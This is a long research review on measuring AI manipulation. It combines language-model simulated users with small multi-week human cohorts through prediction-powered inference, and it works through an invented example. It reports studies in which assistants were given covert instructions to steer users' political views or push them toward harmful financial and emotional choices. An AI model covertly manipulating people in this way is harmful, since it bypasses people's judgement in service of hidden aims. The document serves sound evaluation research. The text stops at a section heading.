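# Combining simulated users with small multi-week human cohorts to measure AI manipulation

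## Why combine simulated users with a small group of real people?

A manipulation evaluation tests whether an AI assistant changes what people believe or choose by getting around their judgement. Most such tests last for one conversation. A multi-session evaluation follows the same users through many conversations over weeks and measures their views at the end. Evaluators can recruit people for this, or they can have a language model play the users, which is faster and usually cheaper but produces data about the model's behaviour, not people's. Some statistical methods let evaluators follow a small group of real people, simulate a much larger one, and use the real group's results to correct the simulated ones. The main method is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which dates from 2023.

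A *session* is one conversation between a user, real or simulated, and the assistant under test. A *simulated user* is a language model prompted or trained to play a person in such a conversation. Some kinds of influence show only across sessions. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who shows signs of distress ten times. Within one conversation, this may be curiosity about the topic, but over ten weekly conversations it may point to something more serious, even though the amount of text is about the same. They expect that persuasion spread thinly over many sessions is similarly harder to detect than persuasion within one.

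### What counts as manipulation

Researchers at Google DeepMind treat manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines rational persuasion as offering facts and reasons and leaving the other person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the evidence. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts more emphasis on concealment and defines manipulation as covert influence that serves a hidden objective.

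Both definitions concern how the influence works, which an attitude scale cannot measure. If someone moves ten points, the scale doesn't show whether good or bad arguments moved them. Akbulut and colleagues accordingly call their own outcome measure "persuasive efficacy". The design of the experiment has to justify the word "manipulation". Here, evaluators randomly assign people to one of two conditions, or *arms*. In the steering arm, the assistant has a covert instruction to move users toward a particular view. In the other arm, people talk to the unmodified assistant. The *manipulation effect* is the average difference in outcome between the steering arm and the unmodified arm, in real people. This uses the word slightly loosely, since a steered assistant that wins someone over with sound evidence also adds to the effect.

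In nine experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far people's beliefs or behaviour changed. Counting manipulative moves in transcripts is easier because it requires no human subjects, but it is not a reliable substitute for measuring those changes. They also point out that an attempt at manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view, so a test on simulated users is informative only to the extent that they respond as real people would. Sabour and colleagues raise a similar concern about using language models as users, because real people's beliefs and emotions develop as they talk, and they have something to lose.

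Nobody can live through the same eight weeks twice, once with each assistant, so evaluators can't observe the effect on any one real person. They can estimate the average effect by randomly assigning people to the two assistants, which makes the groups comparable, and taking the difference between the groups' averages. With a simulated user, evaluators can observe the individual effect by running the same user with both assistants.

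### What people and simulations cost

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gives a good idea of what the human side involves. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot platform, and for eight weeks the assistant in one arm quietly argued against its users' views on universal basic income. They invited 4.97 million registered voters by e-mail, of whom 4,423 enrolled, 3,160 entered the randomized trial and 2,566 completed the final survey. The study took just over 14 weeks from the first enrolment to the last survey. Participants earned $2 for each weekly survey, $4 for each treatment week with at least ten conversations and $10 for the final survey, so someone who did everything would have earned about $56 over the treatment period. The trial produced 202,521 conversations in that period.

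Conversations that require sustained work cost more. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid about $10,000 for 909 conversations (roughly $11 each) in which crowdworkers solved mathematics problems or wrote documents with an assistant. Their simulated users cost less than 3% as much.

The cost of simulating users depends heavily on the model that plays them. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) estimate that 100 valid conversations cost $0.11 with UserLM-2.0, a small model they trained to write like a user, and $205.20 with GPT-5.6-Sol, a general assistant prompted to play one. A conversation is valid if the simulated user stays on task, ends the conversation properly and passes for human with at least one of three detectors. GPT-5.6-Sol passed the detector test only 10.2% of the time, so most of its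 cost comes from conversations that fail. Neither cost estimate includes running the assistant under test.

Time and harm may matter more than money. Simulated sessions can run in parallel, whereas an eight-week human trial can't be shortened, and a developer with five candidate versions of an assistant can't realistically wait for five trials before a release. Mitchell and colleagues list as an advantage of simulation that it can explore damaging trajectories without exposing anyone to them. In their account, simulated users also drift into unrealistic behaviour over long horizons and tend toward stereotypes, while controlled human trials lose participants and may alter the behaviour of people who know they are being watched. They argue for combining the methods because these weaknesses are complementary.

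### Three strategies

Researchers can combine simulated users with real people in more than one way. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska et al., 2026) distinguishes three strategies for drawing conclusions about people from simulated participants.

Under *validate-then-simulate*, researchers first show that the simulation reproduces some known human results. They then use it alone on new questions, on the assumption that the resemblance will carry over. For a manipulation evaluation, this would mean checking simulated users against a few published persuasion experiments and afterwards reporting simulated effects as if they were human ones. The trouble is visible in a simple identity:

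simulated effect = human effect + (average simulator error in the steering arm − average simulator error in the unmodified arm)

If the simulator is wrong by the same amount in both arms, the errors cancel. But if simulated users are swayed by a steering assistant more readily than people are, and this adds 3 points to their attitude change in that arm only, the estimated effect will be 3 points too high. Running more sessions would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number.

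Past agreement with human results cannot rule this out. In the largest comparison that Hullman and colleagues review, which covers 156 published experiments, language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had *not* been significant in people. A model may do well on published experiments because they were in its training data, so its success on them is weak evidence of how it will do on a new one. High accuracy on individual cases does not guarantee accurate overall estimates either. Hullman and colleagues cite a model that labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet nominal 95% confidence intervals built on those labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time, because the errors were related to the variables under study. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for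 Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people and concludes that claims about real users need separate verification with humans.

The second strategy, *simulate-then-validate*, is more modest. Researchers search with the simulation, then test whatever looks promising on people. An evaluator might simulate twenty steering instructions and take the two strongest into a human trial. The trial gives a valid confidence interval for the human effect, but the interval rests on the human data alone, so the simulation doesn't make it more precise. The simulation can also lead researchers to test the wrong instructions. Hullman and colleagues note that simulations tend to exaggerate effects, which produces false leads, and that they are least reliable about the sign of an effect when the effect is small. For a safety evaluation, missing an instruction that works on people but not on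 simulated users seems worse than following a false lead, because that instruction would never reach the human trial.

Hullman and colleagues call the third strategy *statistical calibration*, which includes PPI. The researchers collect real and simulated outcomes for the same small group of people. The average gap between the two is an estimate of the simulator's error, and they use it to correct the results of the much larger simulated group. The resulting confidence interval has to account for sampling error in both the simulated average and the correction. Because they measure this gap on real people in the study, the researchers don't have to assume that the simulator is accurate or that its errors cancel between arms. Of the three strategies, only this one gives a confidence interval for the human effect that uses the simulated data.

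The method still depends on assumptions. The small group and the large one must come from the same population (or researchers must be able to reweight them to match), the simulator must not have been trained on the outcomes it is supposed to predict, and the samples must be large enough for the usual approximations to hold. The gains so far are also small. In one application that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. They also raise the possibility that a researcher with enough human data to estimate the simulator's error reliably could have used the human data alone.

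### A worked example

The following study is invented, and so are all its numbers.

A team of evaluators wants to know whether a steered assistant can shift people's attitudes to a policy over eight weeks. The team gives 4,120 people a baseline questionnaire about their background and opinions. It then draws 120 of them at random as the *cohort*, the small group of real people whose outcomes it will measure over the eight weeks. It assigns 60 of them to each arm, and each person has 24 sessions, three a week. The remaining 4,000 people form the *baseline pool* and answer only the baseline questionnaire.

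The team then builds a *simulated counterpart* for each of the 4,120 people, including the cohort. Each counterpart is a simulated user based on that person's baseline answers, and it goes through all 24 sessions in both arms.

| Quantity | Value (invented) |
|---|---|
| People who answer the baseline questionnaire | 4,120 |
| Cohort | 120 (60 per arm) |
| Baseline pool | 4,000 |
| Sessions per person and arm | 24 over 8 weeks |
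| Real sessions | 120 × 24 = 2,880 |
| Simulated sessions | 4,120 × 2 × 24 = 197,760, or about 198,000 |
| Outcome | change in attitude on a 100-point scale |
| Standard deviation of the outcome, real people | 20 points |
| Standard deviation of the outcome, simulated users | 10 points |
| Simulation correlation (ρ) | 0.35 |

A positive outcome means movement toward the side that the steering assistant favours. The simulation correlation, ρ, is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes across the people in one arm. At 0.35, the simulation only weakly predicts who will move, accounting for about 12% of the variation between people. The cohort is drawn at random to satisfy the first assumption of calibration, that both groups come from the same population.

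The cohort alone would measure the manipulation effect on people with a standard error of √(20²/60 + 20²/60) ≈ 3.7 points. The 95% confidence interval would be about ±7.2 points, which is too wide to be of much use unless the effect is large. Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, which would be about 0.7 points on this scale. The simulation alone would give a standard error of √(10²/4,120 + 10²/4,120) ≈ 0.2 points and an interval of about ±0.4 points, if the two runs of each counterpart are independent, but it would measure the effect only on simulated users.

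At the rates Velez and colleagues paid, the cohort would earn at most $6,720 over the eight weeks, and following all 4,120 people in the baseline pool would cost up to about $231,000. Based on Gul and colleagues' estimates, simulating users for 198,000 valid sessions would cost about $220 with UserLM-2.0 and about $406,000 with GPT-5.6-Sol. Using GPT-5.6-Sol would therefore cost more than paying everyone in the baseline pool to take part.

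### Published precedents

No multi-week manipulation trial with a correction of this kind seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but the parts exist separately. Velez and colleagues ran the long human trial and estimated its effects from people's survey answers. On the simulation side, *BeliefShift* (2026) is a benchmark of 2,400 trajectories, each 10 to 50 sessions long. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, built a simulated user from each participant's demographics and self-description, then repeated the human experiment with these simulated users. Ordinary PPI treats observations as independent, but several sessions with the same person are not. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) derives a version that allows for this dependence and applies it to politicians' appearances on television news.

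The closest published case is *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026), which applied a form of PPI to two field trials promoting COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. The interventions were messages and cash payments, not conversations with an AI. In Ghana, the simulated participants did not improve precision. In Sweden, where the questionnaire asked about attitudes to vaccination, the best model's predictions improved precision as much as adding up to 15% more participants would have, or about 250 people on top of 1,657. A logistic regression on the same four attitude questions came within 3 percentage points of the model's gain in every arm.

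## What have multi-week human studies found?

The most direct evidence on covert persuasion over many sessions comes from the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, who found a very small effect. Most other experiments on how AI affects people's opinions consist of a single conversation, and their effects are much larger. The other multi-week trials mostly concern loneliness, attachment or wellbeing. A simulation of people over several weeks would have to reproduce all of these results.

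### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants first spent four weeks getting used to Velez and colleagues' platform. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three arms. In the steering arm (1,422 people), the assistant was to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular and unconditional payment to everyone. It was to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The control arm (1,106 people) used the unmodified assistant. The other 632 people also used the unmodified assistant for eight weeks, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

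All three groups answered the same questions about UBI just before and just after this last chat. The first set of answers measures the covert effect, and the second measures the overt effect. In each group, 81% of people took the final survey.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes toward the assistant's side by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.069. This effect was significant on the preregistered one-sided test and borderline on a two-sided test. The single overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (0.31 to 0.41). In a hypothetical vote on a universal basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the overt conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

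In the worked example, the overt effect would be 7.2 points, the same as the cohort's margin of error, so the cohort study would detect it only about half the time. It would almost always miss the covert effect.

The covert effect also showed no sign of building up. The researchers asked one of the UBI questions in seven weekly surveys during the trial, and the estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations without a clear trend.

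### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

Both effects come from the same trial, on the same issue and with the same questions, so differences between studies can't explain the tenfold gap. The gap arose partly because the assistant rarely brought up UBI. Each person had about 18 conversations in which it could plausibly have done so, and it did in 11% of them. UBI came up in only about 3.4% of all conversations in the steering arm, and 40% of the people in that arm never encountered it. After five weeks only a third had encountered the topic, so to increase exposure the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform in every arm.

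But low exposure explains only a factor of about two. Being in the steering arm made people 51 percentage points more likely to hear the assistant argue its assigned side. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives 0.068 standard deviations for the people who heard the argument because of their assignment, if the instruction affected attitudes only through those conversations. That is still about a fifth of the overt effect. More exposure also didn't seem to increase the effect. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further.

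The covert arguments were also much weaker. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. In a pilot on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that, in one arm, had a hidden instruction to defend social media. This moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced assistant, about halfway between the two UBI results. The topic was different and the pilot was not preregistered, but the result suggests that a covert instruction can work reasonably well when the conversation is already about the subject it concerns.

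The timing also differed, as the researchers measured the overt effect within minutes, while many people in the steering arm had last heard about UBI days or weeks before the survey. Among those who had an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 standard deviations. This is only suggestive, because people's own behaviour during the trial determined who was in that group. The pilot gives better evidence that the effect fades. It was 0.17 standard deviations while the instruction was live, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after nine weeks. The researchers cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later, so it is unknown how much of the 0.36 would have lasted. Some of the 0.36 may also reflect people guessing what the chat was for, as they rated it far more likely than the autumn chat to be trying to persuade them.

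Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk of chatbots in ordinary use. This seems right for an assistant as restrained as theirs, but it is less clear if a company trains a model to persuade or has it raise a topic more often. Both would be easier to notice, though, and even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to say the platform was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it.

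### What this means for simulated users

If a simulated user reproduced the 0.36 exactly, that would show that it responds to an open argument about as much as people do. But the eight-week result also depends on how often people talk to an assistant about money or work, how they react to a passing remark, and how quickly they forget it, and the match would not test any of these.

To prepare, the researchers replayed 100 opening messages from participants' earlier conversations to the steered assistant. It raised UBI in 30% of cases when instructed to argue for the policy and in 23% when instructed to argue against it. The researchers expected nearly everyone in the steering arm to encounter the topic, but in live use the assistant raised it at a rate of only 3.4%. Part of the reason may be that the earlier conversations included set tasks such as researching economic data. Real people wrote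 the replayed messages, so estimates based on messages that a language model invents could be further off.

The same thing could easily happen in the worked example. If the simulated users have instructions to discuss the policy, each will hear about it in all 24 sessions. If the 120 real people choose their own topics and the policy comes up as rarely as UBI did, each will hear about it in an average of 0.8 sessions (24 × 0.034). The two groups' results could then differ because of this gap in exposure, even if both respond to any given argument in the same way.

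A single-conversation check could also mislead researchers about who is susceptible. The overt conversation moved supporters of UBI more than opponents (0.42 versus 0.22 standard deviations). Covert persuasion moved opponents more than supporters (0.057 versus 0.022), perhaps because the assistant could slip in arguments for UBI more easily than arguments against it. These subgroup comparisons were not preregistered, and the covert ones are imprecise.

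### Single-session experiments

Other single-session experiments have also found that AI can be very persuasive when people discuss a chosen topic. The largest recent set comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and the University of Oxford. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters moved ratings by 8.3 points relative to a chat about a neutral topic. AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did, or about 13 points in total.

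Much of the AI's advantage came from writing more. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it did no better than coached debaters. This is consistent with the weak effect of one or two sentences about UBI in a conversation about something else.

The effects extend to behaviour. In the last of the four experiments, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour from conversations averaging seven minutes.

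These experiments tested open persuasion. Sabour and colleagues tested manipulation more directly, with 233 people who each worked through three hypothetical decisions in one sitting. They chose between products or between ways of handling an emotional problem, and talked to an assistant before giving their final ratings. The neutral assistant tried to help. The two manipulative assistants had a hidden aim of steering people to a harmful option, and one of them also had a list of established psychological tactics. In the emotional scenarios, people shifted to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant and in 13% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, they did so in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant. For the neutral one, the paper's abstract gives 35.8% and its results section 28.3%, so the difference was between 24 and 33 percentage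 points.

The effect is large, but the setting made it easy to obtain. The products had no brand names, participants risked nothing, and every conversation was about the decision they had to make. The assistants also had access to the participant's personality scores.

Akbulut and colleagues got more mixed results from their nine studies for Google DeepMind. Each person had at least five exchanges with a model that argued for one side of a question about public policy, investment or health supplements. The comparison group read cards that also argued for one side, so the results measure what a conversation adds to one-sided text rather than the manipulation effect. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where one version strengthened people's existing leanings less often than the cards did. Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United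 States.

Both manipulation studies found that adding explicit tactics made little difference. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, adding psychological tactics did not raise the rate of harmful choices. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy studies, a model instructed to use manipulative cues did so in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% for a model given only a covert goal, but the two changed beliefs and behaviour about equally often. A simulated user that gives in whenever it meets a textbook tactic would therefore overstate the effect of adding such tactics.

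### Multi-week trials of other outcomes

Three larger trials followed people for two to four weeks as they used or gave up AI assistants. The trials are *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). None measured covert persuasion, but their results show which effects change with repetition. The table compares their designs with that of the UBI trial.

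| Trial | Length | Arms | People at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | 8 weeks | Covert steering; unmodified assistant; unmodified assistant plus one overt conversation | 3,160 → 2,566 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | No AI assistants for 14 days; none for 1 day | 625 → 500 |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Nine: text or one of two voice styles, with three kinds of conversation | 981 in the final sample |
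| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Twenty: five levels of relationship-seeking, emotional or political topics, with or without memory | 2,028 → 1,820 |

Kirk and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between one session and many. They altered the internal activations of the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and inclined to talk about itself. Each participant in the main trial talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. In a separate trial, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

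At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging (out of 100) than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations, a sign of attachment, averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and grew faster with them over the month. After four weeks, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future and 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. A single session had no detectable effect on either. Relationship-seeking had no measurable effect on emotional or social health over the month.

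A test based on one conversation would therefore have overestimated the lasting appeal of these models and missed some of their other effects. In the UBI trial, by contrast, a single conversation had the larger effect. The difference may be that a warm manner is present in every reply, so participants received the treatment in all twenty sessions, while most sessions with the covert persuader contained no persuasion. The size and direction of the error from testing only one session depend on the outcome and on how often people receive the treatment.

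Zhao and colleagues blocked people's access to AI assistants. Two weeks without access reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with one day. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference was 0.16, and differences in people's sense of competence and autonomy had also appeared. The participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and some reported asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. A simulated user that exists only during its sessions has nobody to ask for help outside them, so it could hardly produce this result.

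In this trial, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Unequal dropout can bias a comparison if the people who leave differ from those who stay. Payment is a likely reason for the gap, because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for abstaining and the one-day group only $5.71. Kirk and colleagues kept 90% of their participants to the end and found no difference in dropout between arms.

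The trial by Fang and colleagues, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, is harder to interpret. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Compared with text, the two voice versions were associated with slightly less loneliness (coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03, on a scale from 1 to 4) and less emotional dependence (−0.07 and −0.11, on a scale from 1 to 5). But these comparisons hold daily use constant, and the voice versions led people to talk for longer, so the adjustment may distort the effect. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent, but participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum, so heavy use may not be the cause. Loneliness also fell slightly across the whole sample, but every arm used a chatbot, so the fall could be due to the season.

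Studies lasting a few days are an intermediate option. *Tailored to you* (2026) had 992 people seek advice from a model on five consecutive days, and found that personalised models changed participants' attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information. Five days is probably too short to observe the kind of fading seen over nine weeks in the social-media pilot.

### What limits human cohorts

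Cost is an obvious limit on long studies. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, a fully compliant participant in the two-week group earned $102.25, and Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for completed weeks. The people who end up in long studies are also a selected group. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people, of whom 1,250 were eligible and 625 took part. In Velez and colleagues' study, 52% of the people randomised were registered Democrats, compared with 39% of voters on the files used for recruitment. A correction based on such a cohort describes people who are willing to spend weeks in a study.

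Multi-week studies often don't include the people most at risk. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental health condition or was receiving treatment for one. Kirk and colleagues studied the general population and caution that reports of mental health crises among users suggest ways that vulnerable people could be seriously harmed. Excluding vulnerable people is the right decision when the experimental treatment is meant to manipulate, but it leaves no real outcomes for correcting the simulated users who represent them.

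For similar reasons, researchers can't use outcomes that would matter much to the participants. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they invented the investment funds, the supplements and the charities. They therefore measured effects on low-stakes choices, and we can't tell from their results whether people are easier or harder to manipulate when their savings are involved.

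It is hard to get informed consent while keeping the treatment covert. Velez and colleagues told people at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more guarded than ordinary users. Sabour and colleagues presented their experiment as a study of personalised decision-making and explained its real purpose afterwards. Delaying the explanation is easier to justify when people receive it the same day. In an eight-week trial, someone who changes their mind in the first week could act on the new view for seven more weeks before learning where it came from. Debriefing also limits what researchers can measure. Akbulut and colleagues ended their sessions with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure people had understood. A follow-up survey after that would measure the combined effects of the manipulation and the debriefing.

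Finally, asking people the same question every week may change their answers. They might remember their earlier answer and stick to it, which would hide real changes in their views, or start thinking about a subject they would otherwise have ignored. In the UBI trial, the surveys may well have reminded people of UBI more often than their conversations did. The weekly surveys asked about it seven times, while people in the steering arm had an average of about 2.2 conversations that mentioned it. Since all arms answered the same surveys, repeated questioning doesn't by itself bias the difference between them, but it could if it makes people more resistant to the assistant or more alert to what it is doing.

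Researchers still have good reasons to repeat the questions. Velez and colleagues used six measurements from before the trial to make their estimate more precise, and the weekly answers show that the effect did not build up. To measure the effect of the questions themselves, a team could question a random part of its cohort only in the final week and compare that group with the rest. With only 60 people in each arm, as in the worked example, that comparison could detect only a very large effect.

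## How far do simulated users depart from real ones?

Simulated users are usually more polite than real ones, volunteer more information, complain less, and differ less from one another. When researchers simulate whole experiments, language models are fairly good at predicting which treatments will have the larger effects, but they exaggerate those effects. There is less evidence on persuasion itself, but it suggests people and language models respond to different features of an argument.

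### Three errors with different consequences

A simulated user's error is its outcome minus the real person's outcome. If the average error is the same in both arms, it is a *constant offset* and cancels out of the estimated manipulation effect.

An *arm-dependent error* has a different average in each arm, so it doesn't cancel when the arms are compared. Excessive agreeableness could easily cause one. A simulated user that agrees with whatever the assistant says will move too far toward a view the assistant pushes, but an unmodified assistant gives it little to agree with.

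A *failure to tell people apart* means that the simulation doesn't predict which people will move more than others, so the simulation correlation (ρ) is low. If every simulated user moved by exactly the true average for its arm, the estimated effect would still be correct, but the simulation would contain no information about how individuals differ. A low ρ limits how much precision simulated data can add to a small cohort.

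Simulated users can vary too little even if they correlate perfectly with real ones. If each simulated user deviated from the average in the same direction as its real counterpart but only half as far, the standard deviation would be 10 points instead of 20, as in the worked example, but ρ would still be 1. In the example ρ is only 0.35, so the simulated users vary too little, and most of their variation is also unrelated to that of real people.

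### Ways to build a simulated user

The simplest way to simulate a user is with a persona prompt, which tells a general-purpose model to play a person. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real chatbot conversations with seven simulators' attempts at the same tasks. Some prompts described only "a human user", while others gave a persona suited to the task, such as an adult who has just learned they have diabetes. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 with the generic persona and 2,102 with the specific one. The specific personas also made simulated users reveal more about themselves than real users do, so extra detail in a prompt can make a simulated user less realistic.

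Developers can also add real messages to the prompt. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that draws on 135,915 follow-up messages from users of a Chinese AI assistant. At each turn, the simulator looks up what people wrote after similar replies from the assistant and gives the model three of their messages as examples of tone, length and reaction.

A third option is to train a model on users' messages instead of assistants' replies. UserLM, a forerunner of the UserLM-2.0 model, came closest to real users on most of Liu and colleagues' measures. For example, its mix of praise, complaints and other feedback differed from the real mix by 6.7 on a scale where 0 means identical and 100 means no overlap, compared with 25 to 45 for the prompted models. This comparison favored UserLM, because some of the test conversations came from the same collection as its training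 data. UserLM used a much narrower vocabulary than people do. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, it sometimes left the user's role and introduced itself as the customer service agent. That would be a serious fault in a study where each simulated user has to remain the same person for 24 sessions.

In such a study, the simulated user also needs to remember earlier conversations. A language model retains nothing between conversations, so the evaluators have to give it the transcripts, a summary or a record of the user's current attitude. Any of these could distort the result. Full transcripts give the simulated user better recall than people have, while a summary might omit the passing remarks that a covert persuader relies on.

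A simulated user's recorded attitude may also never change. Hong and colleagues had simulated users rate their own state on four five-point scales after each reply. With one model, all four ratings stayed at their first value throughout 82% of conversations with more than one rated turn. With three other models, the figure was between 8% and 26%. It was below 6% when the prompt described what each rating meant and asked for evidence before the rating, but the researchers tested this prompt on different models, so the wording may not explain the whole improvement. A simulated user whose recorded attitude never changes will show no manipulation effect, however persuasive the assistant is.

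### Simulated customers

Two studies compared people with simulated users on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service requests. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, 451 people and 31 simulators played customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same agent. The table shows some of the differences for GPT-4o.

| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
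| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulators were also less likely than people to accuse the agent of anything when a conversation went badly. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

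In a test on 50 tasks, telling GPT-5-mini what it was getting wrong lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6, because some of its behaviours moved closer to people's and others moved further away. This was a small experiment with one prompt, so a better prompt might still work.

GPT-5.1's questionnaire answers differed from people's in both directions. It gave the agent higher scores than people did for seeming human and for whether they would use it again, but slightly lower scores for completing the task. The outcome in the worked example is also a questionnaire answer, and these results give no reason to expect the same error on every question. The human data are imperfect too, because the participants were acting out someone else's problem. A customer whose own flight is at stake might be even less patient.

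*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of the retail tasks and found that the error depended on the task. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed all five attempts with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with participants in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five attempts, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Part of the gap between simulated users and people is probably due to chance, because an agent may fail five times in a row on a task it can solve.

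The error also differed between groups of people. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The researchers compared every group with the same simulated results, so the simulation couldn't reproduce this difference. Giving each person a simulated counterpart, as in the worked example, makes it possible to represent such differences, but the model may still get them wrong.

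The choice of model for the simulated user also affects the results. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced one Claude model with a later one as the user, the same agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. An evaluator who upgrades the simulator between two tests could therefore mistake the higher score for an improvement in the agent.

### Realistic wording and realistic outcomes

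Realistic wording doesn't ensure that a simulated user behaves realistically. Gul and colleagues used detectors to judge simulated users partly by whether they sounded human. In Hong and colleagues' tests, adding retrieved messages brought the wording closer to that of real users for 11 of 12 models, but it generally didn't help the simulators reproduce users' feedback, such as a dislike or a request for a new answer. On each of three measures of this feedback, only 3 of 10 models improved, and the average result was slightly worse.

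Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *CUEing User Simulators*, using 483 of the human conversations from the Sim2Real study. Their method, CUE, converts a real conversation into a vector that represents the user's style and behaviour, then turns the vector into instructions for a language model. They checked whether the agent succeeded as often with simulated users as with people. When Llama 3.1 8B played the user without any persona, the agent's success rate differed from its rate with people by 21 percentage points. The five more elaborate simulators, including CUE, were off by 32 to 54 points. But with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, CUE reduced the error from 21 points to 12.

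Even then, the simulation reproduced individual outcomes poorly. CUE had access to each full real conversation, but its best score for predicting which ones had ended in success was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5. Kantharuban and Mueller recommend checking outcomes directly, which for a manipulation evaluation means comparing attitude change.

Dou and colleagues report the most encouraging result, from a comparison of how simulated and real users rated AI assistants. Adding a detailed user profile to the simulator's prompt raised the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 in mathematics tutoring, and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. In tutoring, the most useful profile described only how the person interacted, such as their message length and how they asked for clarification.

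These correlations are not estimates of ρ, though. They compare 27 group averages in each task, such as the average rating of one assistant on problems of one difficulty level, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Those differences were large. In about a third of the 34 pairs of people who had worked on the same problem with the same assistant, one person reached the correct answer and the other didn't.

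Dou and colleagues also extracted the profiles from the same conversations that the simulated users were meant to reproduce, so a profile could include which concepts the student had struggled with. In the worked example, the team has to build each counterpart before the first session, using only baseline answers, so it can't expect the same gain.

### Do simulated users change their minds as people do?

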